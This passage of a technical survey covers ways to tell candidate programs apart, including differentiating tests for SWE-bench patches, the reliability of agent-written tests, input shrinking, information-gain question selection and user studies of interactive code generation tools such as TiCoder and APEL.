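Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compare two patches for the same issue, which is close to the problem of separating candidates in a pool. Their tool, PatchDiff, takes a *plausible patch*, meaning one that passes the existing tests whether or not it is correct, and compares it with the patch that the project's developers wrote. It looks for *differentiating tests*, which pass under one patch and fail under the other.

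1. PatchDiff runs the project's own tests under both patches and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that a patch modified. The first function in the chain that is not itself test code becomes a target. Developers already test these functions directly, so they usually have definite expectations about how they behave.
2. It keeps up to ten targets, choosing those with the fewest calls between them and the modified code.
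3. For each target, a model receives both patches, the relevant code and an example chain of calls under each patch. The prompt tells it to work out how the patches affect the target and then write tests that separate them. The model produces ten responses.
4. If a set of tests fails to separate the patches and some of the tests fail under both, the model gets two chances to repair them so that they pass under the developers' patch.
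5. PatchDiff discards tests that enter the project through some other function. It runs the rest 20 times under each patch and keeps a test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

Wang and colleagues applied PatchDiff to 877 plausible patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. PatchDiff, using the small and inexpensive model GPT-4o mini, flagged 260 of the patches (29.6%) as behaving differently from the developers' patches. Running every test the developers wrote, instead of only the test files that SWE-bench uses, still missed 82.7% of the flagged patches.

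One of the issues concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating a point with the option `evaluate=False` produced an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. An agent's patch fixed this by skipping the check whenever someone used the option. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' patch correctly raised the error, while the agent's patch accepted the point. A reviewer judging the patch by reading it would have had to look up two other functions to learn why the original check failed.

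A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the flagged patches and found that 22 were incorrect and four were correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. In one of these cases, saving a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib caused an error. The developers' patch and the agent's patch both fixed the error, but after the chart was reloaded, the drawing surface attached to it was available only with the developers' patch. Someone who knew how the software would be used might have been able to say straight away which behaviour was right, and PatchDiff's test already showed the difference they would need to judge.

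Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches that were compatible with them. Neither exposed any differences, while PatchDiff exposed one for 56 patches. This is limited evidence against coverage-directed testing, because Pynguin produced tests for only three of the patches and CoverUp for 40. Most of their failures came from crashes and difficulty setting up the projects.

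PatchDiff relies on a trusted patch only to repair tests. Either of two candidates from a pool could replace that patch, because the tests would only need to distinguish the candidates, and a person would judge correctness.

### Letting generated tests give the verdict

Coding agents often write tests to check their own patches, and these tests include the model's view of the correct result. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliable such tests are. Its benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, each with an issue, the original faulty code and a reference patch. It also contains 82,579 patches by coding agents, which the official tests classify as 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect. An agent writes a set of tests for each task, and the benchmark runs them on the faulty code, the reference patch and all the other patches.

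Some earlier benchmarks, such as SWT-Bench, checked only that tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference patch. Others, such as SWE-Mutation, also ran the tests on incorrect patches. Lu and colleagues measure how many incorrect patches the tests reject and how many correct ones they accept. Their strictest score counts a task only if the tests reject the faulty code and every incorrect patch and accept every correct patch.

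| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best strict score, and on 59% of tasks its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch. The tests also rejected about half of the correct patches, so filtering a pool of candidates with them would remove most of the bad ones but also many good ones.

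The strict score is very demanding because one wrong verdict fails a task, and tasks average about 133 patches. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks that were easy for all their trial agents. The official tests define which patches count as correct, but PatchDiff's results show that such tests miss real differences, so some of the rejected "correct" patches may be faulty.

One task shows how the errors arise. The web server Caddy failed to start if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted an incorrect patch because they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also rejected a correct patch because they required an error if the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require. The issue did not mention the order or the empty setting.

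An empty setting is still a good distinguishing input, since some patches raise an error on it and others don't. The problem arose because the model also decided which result was right. If a person sees the different results and chooses between them, the model's guess about the expected output does no harm. Tests that are unreliable for judging patches could therefore still provide useful inputs for a person to review, although Lu and colleagues did not test this use.

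### Shrinking an input

An input from a fuzzer or a model may be long and full of irrelevant detail, which makes it hard for a person to work out the right output. A computer can shorten the input before anyone sees it by deleting part of it, running the candidates again, and keeping the shorter version if they still disagree. *Delta debugging* does this systematically, trying large deletions first and then smaller ones, and stops when removing any single element would make the disagreement disappear. Some testing tools, such as the Python library Hypothesis, also replace the remaining values with simpler ones.

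One of Mokav's inputs shows how much shortening an input can help. Two programs were supposed to find the longest gap between vowels in a string, including the distances from each end of the string. One ignored the distance from the start to the first vowel. Mokav needed all ten rounds to find BYAIAUOIEOAA, an input that exposed the mistake. Deleting letters from this string reduces it to BAA, on which one program returns 1 and the other returns 2. The first vowel is the second letter, so anyone who knows the task can see that 2 is correct.

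Shrinking the list [3,1,3,2] while A and B still disagree gives [3,1,3], and simplifying the values gives [1,0,1]. But B and D return the same output on both of these shorter lists, so neither can separate all four behaviours in one question. In fact, no list of three elements can do so. If all three elements are different, A, B and C agree. If there is a repeat, at most two different values remain, and these have only two possible orders, so at least two of A, B and D must agree. To preserve the separation, a tool has to check after every deletion that all the groups still return different outputs. Otherwise, it can use a shorter input and ask a second question.

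Shrinking can also change what the question is about. Suppose two candidates treat repeats differently and one also crashes on an empty list. Deleting every element leaves an input on which they still disagree, but the question is now about empty lists, and the answer won't show how to handle repeats. One way to prevent this is to reject any deletion that turns a normal result into an error. The tool must also check that each shortened input is still valid, because deleting characters from a date or a configuration file can easily produce input the program was never meant to accept.

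## Choosing the next question and counting how many are needed

Several inputs may separate the candidates, but some save the person much more work than others. In the running example, an answer about [3,1,3,2] leaves a single behaviour, while an answer about [1,1,2] can leave six of the eight candidates.

After a person answers a question about an input x, only the candidates that return the expected output on x remain in the version space. The computer has already run every candidate on x, so before anyone answers, it can list the possible outputs and which candidates would remain for each. Researchers use this list to rank questions in two main ways.

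### Two ways to rank questions

For each input x, the largest group of candidates that return the same output is the most that could remain after the answer. The *worst-case rule* selects the input for which this group is smallest. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea as *pruning power*, the fraction of programs that the least helpful answer would eliminate. In the example, [1,1,2] has a pruning power of 2/8, and both [2,1,2] and [3,1,3,2] have 5/8.

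The other rule maximises *information gain*, which requires a probability for each cluster. The simplest choice is the cluster's share of the pool, so A, B, C and D have probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty about which cluster is right:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_k log₂ p_k).

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero if one cluster is certain to be right, and log₂ k if k clusters are equally likely. For the eight candidates, it is 1.91 bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

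For [2,1,2], the answer [2,1] has probability 3/8 and leaves only A. The answer [1] has probability 2/8 and leaves only C. The answer [1,2] has probability 3/8 and leaves two B candidates and one D, with 0.92 bits of uncertainty among them. The average uncertainty after the answer is 3/8 × 0.92 = 0.34 bits, so the gain is 1.91 − 0.34, or about 1.56 bits.

| Question | Sizes of the groups | Most that can survive | Information gain |
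|---|---|---|---|
| What should [1,2,3] give? | 8 | 8 | 0 bits |
| What should [1,1,2] give? | 6, 2 | 6 | 0.81 bits |
| What should [2,1,2] give? | 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 1.56 bits |
| What should [3,1,3,2] give? | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.91 bits |
| Is [3,1,2] right for [3,1,3,2]? | 5, 3 | 5 | 0.95 bits |

The worst-case rule ranks [2,1,2] and [3,1,3,2] equally, because three candidates can survive either question. But the three survivors of [3,1,3,2] all behave like A, so no more questions are needed, while the three survivors of [2,1,2] may include both B and D. Information gain accounts for this difference. Counting surviving clusters instead of surviving candidates would also break the tie, since [3,1,3,2] always leaves one cluster and [2,1,2] can leave two.

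### Why the gain equals the entropy of the output

There is a quicker way to calculate the gain. Let C be the right cluster and Y the person's answer. The uncertainty about C and Y together is the same whichever of them one learns first:

H(C) + H(Y given C) = H(Y) + H(C given Y).

If the programs are deterministic and the person makes no errors, the right cluster fully determines the answer, so H(Y given C) is zero. Rearranging gives

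H(C) − H(C given Y) = H(Y).

The left side is the information gain, and the right side is the entropy of the predicted output. A tool therefore only has to count how many candidates return each output. On [2,1,2], the outputs have shares of 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, and their entropy is 1.56 bits, as before. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result as a rule to ask the question whose answer the system can least predict. If people sometimes answer wrongly, H(Y given C) is above zero and has to be subtracted. Otherwise, a question that everyone answers by guessing would score highly because its answers are unpredictable, even though they provide no information.

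The number of possible answers limits how much information a question can provide. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all the programs are equally likely, the best question with n possible answers splits them into n equal groups. This gains log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question and two for a question with four options. Asking only whether [3,1,2] is right for [3,1,3,2] gives up half the available information, because "no" leaves five candidates with three different behaviours. Kobalczyk and colleagues still favour questions with few possible answers, because a person has to examine every option on a long list.

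For yes-or-no questions, the two rules always select the same input, because the entropy of a two-way split falls as the larger side grows. With more possible answers, they can select different inputs. Suppose one input splits eight candidates into groups of four and four, and another into groups of five, one, one and one. The worst-case rule selects the first input, which always removes four candidates. Information gain selects the second, which provides 1.55 bits rather than 1.00, although it removes only three candidates five times out of eight. The worst-case rule suits someone who wants a firm limit on the number of questions, while information gain suits someone who wants few questions on average.

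Le and colleagues also used their synthesizer's existing ranking of programs by plausibility. One of their scores favoured questions that would leave a highly ranked program whatever the answer.

### The fewest and the most questions

Suppose there are k clusters, one of which is right, and each question has at most b possible answers. A plan for asking questions is a tree in which each answer leads to another question or to a final cluster. If the plan never asks more than q questions, the tree has at most b^q endings. Every cluster needs its own ending, so b^q must be at least k. Finding the right cluster therefore takes at least log_b k questions, rounded up, in the worst case. For four clusters, this minimum is two yes-or-no questions or one question with four options. For a thousand clusters, it is ten yes-or-no questions.

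This limit assumes that suitable inputs exist. If each question is only guaranteed to separate at least two of the surviving clusters, any answer still eliminates at least one, because clusters with different outputs can't all match it. So k clusters need at most k − 1 questions.

Some pools do need that many. Suppose eight candidates calculate a shipping fee and agree except that each exempts a different country. A question about an order to Norway tests only the candidate that exempts Norway. If the person expects a fee, that candidate is removed and seven remain. Each later question also tests only one candidate, so the person answers seven questions in the worst case. If all eight candidates are equally likely to be right, the average is about 4.4 questions, and the first has a gain of only 0.54 bits. Neither rule can do better, because every available question splits the candidates in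 the same proportions. Asking instead whether any of four named countries is exempt, and continuing to halve the candidates this way, would take only three questions.

### Planning several questions ahead

Both rules are *greedy*, meaning they select the best next question without considering which questions could follow it. This can lead to a poor choice. Suppose nine candidates combine one of three ways to handle blank cells with one of three sort orders. One input reveals how a candidate handles blanks and another reveals its sort order, so these two questions always identify the right candidate, and each has a gain of 1.58 bits. A third input splits the nine candidates into groups of three, two, two and two, for a gain of 1.97 bits, so the information gain rule selects it first. The group of three might contain two candidates that handle blanks alike and two that sort alike. Neither of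 the other inputs can then separate all three candidates, and the person may have to answer a third question.

Finding the best complete plan is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved this in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* for plans that minimise the average number of yes-or-no questions. Tiwari and colleagues point out that minimising the worst-case number is also NP-hard. They derive this from *set cover*, the problem of finding the fewest groups that together include every item in a collection.

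Suppose the shipping example also has a candidate that charges for every country, and each available question asks whether any country in some fixed group is exempt. If that candidate is right, every answer is "no", and the person can stop only when the groups asked about together include every country. Finding the smallest set of questions that does this is a set cover problem.

The difficulty hardly matters for a small pool, because eight clusters have only 255 possible sets of survivors. A computer can start with the smallest sets and work out which question for each set leads to the fewest further questions. With 10,000 inputs, this takes about 2.5 million simple steps. The work doubles with each extra cluster, so exact planning becomes impractical somewhere between a few dozen clusters and the thousands a synthesizer may have to consider.

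Greedy selection also has guarantees for larger sets. As Chan and Cotterell summarise it, Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a Greedy Active Learning Strategy*, proved that the greedy rule needs on average at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The factor is about 55 for a million equally likely programs. It is 8.3 for the eight candidates in the running example, where the least likely cluster has a probability of 1/8, but the k − 1 limit already guarantees at most three questions there, so the theorem adds nothing. Golovin and Krause (2011), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, traced guarantees of this kind to diminishing returns, meaning that the total weight of candidates a question is expected to remove never grows as other answers come in.

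Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Query*, were concerned that choosing one question at a time could lead to a poor series, so they trained a neural network to propose inputs that would be informative together. They tested it on Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. An existing synthesis model reproduced the exact program in 41.1% of cases with five examples from their network, 41.2% with examples designed for good coverage, and 29.4% with random ones. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement over random examples came from considering the inputs together.

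### Adaptive questions and fixed test sets

An alternative is to prepare one set of inputs that separates every pair of clusters, and ask the person for the right output on all of them. This can take many more answers. Suppose eight candidates give free shipping on orders over €10, €20, €30 and so on up to €80. An order of €45 splits them four and four. Each later question can halve the remaining candidates, so three questions are enough. A fixed set needs seven orders, one for each pair of neighbouring limits, because the candidates with limits of €30 and €40, for example, differ only on orders between those amounts. With 1,024 possible limits, choosing each question after the previous answer takes 10 questions, while a fixed set needs 1,023.

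With a fixed set of questions, the person can answer them all in one sitting or divide them among colleagues, and nobody has to wait for the computer between answers. In the running example, a fixed set requires no extra questions, since the smallest one contains only [3,1,3,2]. Finding the smallest set is also a set cover problem, where the items are pairs of clusters and each input covers the pairs it separates.

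### Sampling from very large program sets

The spreadsheet synthesizers described earlier could store far more programs than a computer can run. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by sampling. According to Barnaby and colleagues, the paper's tool, SampleSy, draws programs from the version space and selects the question whose worst answer eliminates the most sampled programs. This question's pruning power is, with a known probability, close to that of the best question available.

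A sample is enough to choose a question because the choice depends only on the share of programs that return each output. With 2,000 random programs, the estimated share for a particular output is within about two percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, whether the full set has a million programs or 10⁵⁰. The sample is used only to choose the question, so programs outside it remain in the stored version space and later answers can still lead to them. A pool generated by a language model has no larger stored set from which to recover a missing program.

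Tiwari and colleagues combined sampling with information gain to select *significant inputs* for text transformations. Their tool samples both the highest-ranked programs and random ones, giving somewhat more weight to higher-ranked programs. It also narrows down the inputs, because a table may have tens of thousands of rows, many of them alike. One method groups the rows by the form of the top-ranked program's output and considers a few from each group. If a program meant to extract a year returns four digits on most rows and something else on one, that row is worth asking about.

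Nine versions were tested on 791 tasks, with a computer supplying the correct answers. In the baseline, the simulated user checked the current program's results and corrected the first mistake.

| Method | Tasks solved within three rounds | Questions where the program was already right | Times it stopped with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| User finds each mistake | 109 | 0 | 4,840 |
| Information gain, inputs not grouped | 110 | 5,082 | 3 |
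| Information gain, inputs grouped by output | 690 | 276 | 193 |

Information gain alone did not reduce the number of rounds. It spared the user from searching for mistakes, but many of its questions only confirmed what the program already did. Grouping the inputs brought the large improvement, but also led to stopping too early more often. Tiwari and colleagues consider stopping too early more serious than asking about a result that was already right, because the user then has to find the remaining mistake or may not notice it. A correct result only needs confirming, although many such questions could irritate people.

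The tool also treats every failed run as a different output, because two programs that cannot process "ABC" may still behave differently from each other. An input on which three sampled programs all fail therefore has the maximum entropy of 1.58 bits, but it would have zero entropy if the failures counted as the same output. How the tool compares errors can thus determine which question the person receives first.

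### SmartLabel and unreliable predictions

Barnaby and colleagues studied programs that call a neural network, such as one that crops a photo to the people holding baseball bats. If the network misses a bat, the right program returns the wrong photo, and the usual update discards that program because its output doesn't match the person's correct answer. Their tool, SmartLabel, has each network return a set of plausible labels and discards a program only if none of those labels would make its output match the person's answer. It can also ask the person about a label directly, for example whether a handwritten digit is a 0 or an 8.

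On 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with photographed digits, SmartLabel found the intended program 98% of the time, compared with 65% for SampleSy, which accepts the networks' labels as correct. Each task began with about 1,500 programs and 800 possible questions on average. A computer answered the questions using the correct program and labels.

Barnaby and colleagues then compared three ways to select questions within SmartLabel. The worst-case rule needed 4.9 questions on average, a rule that maximised the *expected* share of programs eliminated needed 7.9, and random selection needed 93.9. The expected-value rule took its probabilities from the networks' confidence, which was sometimes high when they were wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on bad probabilities than against averaging over answers. For ordinary deterministic programs,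 the probabilities come from counting the candidates' outputs, but these can also mislead if the most common behaviour among the candidates is not what the person wants.

### Choosing questions about a language model's programs

Kobalczyk and colleagues applied information gain directly to code from language models. In each round, the model writes several programs that pass all the tests so far, along with five possible questions. The computer runs the programs to find how each question would divide them, then selects the question with the highest gain. The answer becomes a new test and goes into the prompt for the next round. A question asks the answerer either to accept or reject a complete test or to supply the output for a given input. The comparison method skips the selection step and uses a question that the model writes.

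They used 48 tasks from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, which has harder contest problems, and left out tasks that the models already solved nearly every time. One of the ambiguous HumanEval tasks they discuss, a version of the running example, is to remove elements that occur more than once, which could turn [4,4,3,5,5] into either [4,3,5] or [3]. Reference programs supplied the answers, so every answer was correct and took no human effort.

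The following table shows the average share of generated programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions about outputs.

| Model and tasks | Before any question | Model's own question | Highest-gain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | 47% | 76% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, APPS | 32–33% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 35–36% | 75% | 87% |

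Most of the improvement came from having answers at all. Selecting the questions added 7 to 12 points in three of the four cases and almost nothing in the other. Kobalczyk and colleagues remark that the advantage is smaller for more capable models, which fits the HumanEval results, but on APPS the stronger model benefited more. The advantage may depend more on how much room for improvement the tasks leave. The answers narrowed down the pool of programs, and the model also received them as examples, so it could write better programs in the next round.

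### A bound that depends on the model's expectations

Chan and Cotterell use the probabilities a language model assigns to programs as the *prior*, the weight each program has before the first question. Their algorithm selects the question with the highest information gain, updates the weights after each answer, and stops when one cluster has more than half the total weight.

Suppose the right cluster starts with weight p, which is at most 1/2, and the most likely answer to each question has a probability of at most 2^(−γ). Even the least surprising answer then provides at least γ bits. Each answer removes weight from other clusters, so after rescaling, the right cluster's share grows by a factor of at least 2^γ. It passes 1/2 after at most

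⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 1/1,024 and every answer provides at least one bit, the limit is ten questions. The quantity γ is closely related to the worst-case rule, because the rule minimises the share of the largest group. In the running example, [1,1,2] guarantees 0.42 bits and both [2,1,2] and [3,1,3,2] guarantee 1.42.

The bound limits the number of questions but does not guarantee the right result. Suppose the person wants D, the sorted list, and the tool has not found [3,1,3,2], so it asks about [2,1,2]. The answer [1,2] leaves two B candidates and one D. B now has two-thirds of the weight, so the algorithm stops and returns a B program. Chan and Cotterell prove that the algorithm can return the wrong cluster only when a cluster with more initial weight than the right one fits every answer so far, as B does here.

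### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. Instead of a written request, the solver gets one or ten examples of a function's behaviour. It can ask for the function's output on other inputs, up to a total of 30 examples including the initial ones, and has to write a function that behaves the same way. In the benchmark's own method, a language model selects the inputs and stops when it is confident. It can also submit two functions to a checker that returns a counterexample if a function is wrong. The new algorithm is not allowed to use the checker.

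The algorithm used 64 sampled programs at a time and a set of 64 inputs. These were the results with one initial example:

| Model | Examples used, model alone | Examples used, algorithm | Correct, model alone | Correct, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 | 12.9 | 12.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5 | 9.0 | 14.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.1 | 10.8 | 25.0% | 33.4% |
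| Olmo 3 7B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 16.2 | 13.5 | 23.9% | 17.0% |

Accuracy rose for five models and fell by about seven points for Ministral 8B. With ten initial examples, Olmo 3 7B gained the most, 22 points, and Ministral 8B again did worse than on its own, scoring 22.6% instead of 26.4%. These models are small and far weaker than those programmers now use, so their low accuracy is weak evidence about current tools.

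The average numbers of examples in the table are misleading about how many questions a person would face. Runs that returned a program used 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the initial one, or one to two questions. The table's averages are much higher, apparently because a run counts as having used all 30 examples if no sampled program fitted the answers. Between 13% and 49% of runs ended this way, depending on the model.

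The choice of rule made little difference. Information gain saved about one example per run compared with random questions, and the four selection methods differed in accuracy by at most six percentage points for any model. In a smaller test on 100 problems, Chan and Cotterell gave all fitting programs equal weight and compared the worst-case rule with information gain. The worst-case rule used slightly more examples with one model, about the same number with another, and fewer with the third. Random questions did far worse in SmartLabel's tests, but SmartLabel continues until all remaining programs are equivalent. Good selection has much less opportunity to help if a tool stops at a majority after one or two questions.

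### The cost of an overconfident prior

The prior itself was unreliable. For all six models, Chan and Cotterell found that the heaviest cluster was the right one much less often than its weight implied. When the algorithm stopped, it had given the chosen cluster a probability of more than one half, but by their figures the returned program was correct in only about 28% of these runs for Olmo 3 7B and 48% for Qwen2.5 32B, with the other models in between. Overconfidence is not the only reason for this gap, because a program can match the hidden function on all 64 inputs and still fail on another. With more inputs, the algorithm settled on the right cluster less often, but when it did, the program was more likely to be correct.

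Evidence on whether to use the model's probabilities is mixed. Chan and Cotterell found that their weights required fewer examples than equal weights for all six models, with no significant change in accuracy. But in an animal guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that treating the model's sampled guesses as equally likely led to better questions. After ten questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the right animal at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 with equal weights, and at 4.1 with the model's probabilities.

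A tool can avoid much of this risk by continuing, as in the basic procedure, until all surviving candidates agree on every input tried. The weights then affect only the order of the questions, so a bad prior wastes some of the person's time but cannot eliminate the right cluster. The number of extra questions is limited, since a pool of eight never needs more than seven in total. In the example where the person wants D, the tool asks one more question, about the list [2,1], which B leaves unchanged and D sorts.

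## What people are asked and how well they answer

The rules for choosing questions assume that the person answers correctly, but people make mistakes, and they make more on some kinds of question than on others. In the running example, a tool could ask about repeated values in several ways, which differ in how much the person has to work out and how many candidates the answer removes.

### Five forms of question

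| Form | Example | What the person must do | What remains after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply an output | What should [3,1,3,2] give? | Work out the result and type it | One cluster, or nothing if no candidate returns that result |
| Accept or reject an output | Should [3,1,3,2] give [3,1,2]? | Check one result | 3 candidates after "yes", 5 after "no" |
| Pick an output | Should [3,1,3,2] give [3,1,2], [1,3,2], [1,2] or [1,2,3]? | Compare the options | One cluster, or nothing after "none of these" |
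| Choose a described behaviour | If a value appears more than once, should the result contain one copy of it or none? | Understand a general rule | 6 candidates after "one copy", 2 after "none" |
| Answer in words | What should happen to repeated values? | Explain what they want | All 8, until a model interprets the answer |

Picking the expected output from a list rules out as many candidates as entering it by hand, and it saves typing. But the options can mislead people. For example, someone may want to remove only adjacent duplicates when no candidate does this. Typing the expected output would show that every candidate is wrong, but if they are shown four plausible lists, they may pick one even when "none of these" is an option.

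A described behaviour covers many inputs. The answer "none" rules out candidates A, B and D because they all keep a copy of any repeated value. The person doesn't have to calculate anything, but they do have to understand the description the way it was meant. An answer in words can express anything, including a behaviour that no candidate has, but a computer can't test a program directly against an answer such as "keep the most recent one".

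### Accepting a test or supplying its output

TiCoder, the system by Lahiri and others, uses the first two forms. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. From a description and a function header, a model writes a pool of candidates and a set of tests, 100 and 50 respectively in the benchmark experiments. To get the tests, TiCoder gives the model the function with an empty body and the start of an assertion to complete. Each test therefore includes the model's guess at the right output.
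2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. If P candidates pass a test and F fail it, the test scores min(P, F) / max(P, F). An even split scores 1, and a test that every candidate passes scores 0.
3. The user sees the test with the highest score and says whether it should pass, should fail or is undefined, meaning that the function was never supposed to accept that input. In a second version, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output.
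4. If the test should pass, TiCoder removes every candidate that returns something else. If it should fail, TiCoder removes the candidates that return the rejected output. If the user supplies an output, only candidates that return it survive. "Undefined" removes nothing.
5. After a fixed number of questions, TiCoder returns the approved tests and the surviving candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

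In one task, the function should accept two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user would say no, and TiCoder would remove candidates that allow three sequences.

One weakness of the score is that it is the same in both versions of TiCoder, although an output supplied by the user can remove more candidates. In the running example, a test that [3,1,3,2] gives [3,1,2] scores 3/5, and so does a test that [2,1,2] gives [1,2]. The first test is better if the user will correct a wrong output, because it separates all four behaviours.

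Second, the score leaves out candidates that crash. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a function that calculates the proportion of zeros in a list. The highest-scoring test used an empty list, on which 8 candidates passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference program crashed too, so the right answer was "undefined" and the question eliminated no candidates.

Accept-or-reject questions also work for tests that do more than pair an input with an output. For example, a test might put an item on a stack and check that the next item taken off is the same one. Writing that check from scratch would be much harder than accepting or rejecting it.

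### TiCoder with simulated answers

Fakhoury and colleagues first had the benchmarks' reference programs answer the questions, so every answer was correct. They tested seven models on 427 tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. The table shows the share of tasks solved by an older code model and by the chat model that was strongest at the start.

| Model and tasks | One sampled program | 1 accept/reject answer | 5 accept/reject answers | 1 answer with output | 5 answers with outputs | Any of 100 candidates correct |
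|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 48% | 68% | 82% | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP | 70% | 81% | 83% | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30% | 52% | 74% | 57% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval | 63% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% | 90% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from the first question, and supplying outputs added only two or three points after five questions. The weaker model gained more from further questions and from supplied outputs. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 45.97 points after five questions, but the 14 results listed in the paper show average gains of about 33.5 points with supplied outputs and about 26 points with accept-or-reject answers.

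Even these gains may not come from the answers alone. The starting figure is for a single sampled program, while TiCoder returns the remaining program that passes the most generated tests. That ranking could improve on a random choice before anyone answers a question, and the results don't include a score for the ranking without questions.

### How 15 programmers answered

In the human study, 15 programmers from industry and academia each completed three short Python tasks. Each task had five programs, one correct and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which program was correct, if any. They could run the code but not edit it.

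Each participant used a different assistant for each task. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests should pass, removed the programs that contradicted the answers and showed the rest. The third asked for the outputs of the same two tests instead. Correct answers still left three or four programs to review.

| Average result | No questions | Accept or reject | Supply outputs |
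|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decision | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task, including questions | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Self-reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced cognitive load, a combined rating of mental demand, effort, pace, stress and confidence. Only accept-or-reject questions significantly improved correctness, and the differences in time were not significant. With 15 participants and one task per assistant, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

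The questions also helped people understand the task. One task asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence". Participants without questions had trouble saying what confused them until they made up an example, while those who were shown a test could point to it.

The most revealing mistakes came from a task to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Every participant accepted 0 when the assistant proposed it, but when participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, the first gap in the list. That wrong answer eliminated the correct program from the candidates.

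This doesn't show that people are generally better at checking outputs than at supplying them. The proposed output was correct, and Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants might have missed the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. On another task, the assistant wrongly proposed that the function should accept "Hello_world", and everyone rejected the proposal, but the capital letter made that error fairly easy to see.

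On the product task, everyone answered the questions correctly, but two people who had supplied outputs still chose a faulty program from those that remained.

### Picking an output from a small database

Asking people about a database query is harder because its input is a whole database. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system that builds very small databases for these questions. One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query found the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names on both lists. The mistake is hard to see in the code but obvious when Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets.

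APEL first has Codex, an early OpenAI code model, write up to 4,000 queries for a request. It groups queries that return the same results on 1,000 random databases, keeps the 16 largest groups, and uses each group's share as its starting probability. To find a question, APEL starts with many large random databases, keeps the one with the highest expected information gain, and repeatedly deletes 5% of its records at random. If a deletion lowers the gain, APEL tries up to 20 alternatives and accepts the best. Of the databases it passes through that have at most 30 records, it selects the most informative, breaking ties by choosing the smallest. It also hides tables and columns that don't appear in any candidate query.

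Small databases can also be confusing. Random values might place the United States in Asia, so APEL copies values from a real sample database. A person might still have to find the maximum of an empty column. To make this less likely, APEL adds an artificial candidate that always returns an empty value and assigns it a probability of 1/16. The search then favours databases on which the real candidates return something.

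In APEL, the person sees the request, the database, up to six different outputs and a "none of the above" option. They answer up to three questions, and APEL stops early if one cluster's probability passes 90%.

In a simulation on about 500 requests, a computer answered each question by picking the output of the expert-written query in Spider, a collection of requests and their queries. Accuracy rose from 72%, using Codex's most common answer, to 91% after an average of 1.8 questions. The best possible result was 94%, because the 16 clusters did not always include the expert's query. The databases for each request had about 10 records in total, compared with more than 33,000 in the original sample databases.

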